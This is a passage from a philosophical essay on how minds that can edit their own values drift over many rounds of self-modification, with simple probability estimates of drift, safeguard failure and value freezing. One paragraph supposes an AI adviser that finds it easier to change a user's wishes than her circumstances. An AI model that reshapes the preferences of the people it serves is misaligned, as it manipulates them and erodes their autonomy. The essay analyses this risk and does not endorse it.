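Carlsmith accepts that there is sometimes no prior fact about what a person values. A small child may be neither generous nor selfish, so parents who teach sharing cannot merely be helping the child discover its existing values. He thinks adults are partly unformed too. He argues that shaping such people need not be tyranny, and that consent, understanding, the freedom to leave and the method used all matter. Offering someone a thought experiment is very different from rewiring their neurons, even though both alter the brain. He also distinguishes changing an existing person against their will from creating a new person who has other values and is glad to exist. Uploading makes this distinction harder to apply. If the composer copies herself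 and edits the copy before it wakes, she may have created a new person, or she may have altered herself without the copy's agreement.

The power to edit values also affects anyone who asks for help. Suppose a person relies on an AI adviser whose only aim is to give her whatever she values. It can change her circumstances to suit her wishes or change her wishes to suit her circumstances, and the second may be easier. One writer compares such a system to a car that steers wherever a weathervane on its own front points. The adviser could try not to influence her, but all useful advice would. It could ignore wishes that came from lies, terror or addiction, since these do recognizable damage, but it would still miss gentle and pleasant changes that leave no such trace.

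### Predicting a mind after many rounds

We can predict that the chess robot will still want to win at chess after a thousand successful upgrades, provided that each version can foresee the effects of the next. The composer's present values are a much weaker guide to what she will want after a thousand rounds of self-modification, partly because we don't know her values fully, but also because there is nothing to extrapolate from where she has no definite ranking now.

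Small steady pressures matter more than accidents as the rounds add up. In the model without a pull, a push of 0.1 units per round in one direction moves her 10 units in 100 rounds, about as far as the random moves typically do. After 10,000 rounds, the push has moved her 1,000 units and the random moves only about 100. Knowing who sells the enhancements and which minds prosper may therefore be more useful for predicting her distant values than knowing what she cares about today. We also should not expect the accidents to return her to her original values. A random walk on a three-dimensional grid has about a one in three chance of ever returning to its starting point. The chance is lower with more dimensions, and people can change in many more than three ways.

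A safeguard improves these predictions only while it works. If it has a 1% chance of failing permanently in each round, it has a 37% chance of lasting 100 rounds and less than a 1% chance of lasting 500. The chance of permanent freezing also adds up over the rounds. If the composer has a 1% chance in each round of fixing her values for good, perhaps because she is tired of doubt or wants others to trust her, she will almost certainly do so within 500 rounds. On average she would do it after about 100 rounds, and by then random moves alone would typically have taken her 10 units from where she began.

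If anything like this is right, the decisions people make early on will matter most. In a related estimate for civilization as a whole, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* predicts that the variance in how valuable the future could be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or a loss of power to AI. That estimate is one person's judgment about societies, and it doesn't show how quickly a single mind's values would become fixed.

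A mind that has been through many rounds may therefore look much more like the chess robot than the composer does. It may have clear goals, rank its options consistently and resist any change to what it wants. An observer could predict its next decision quite well, but would be wrong to infer that the composer had wanted those things all along.
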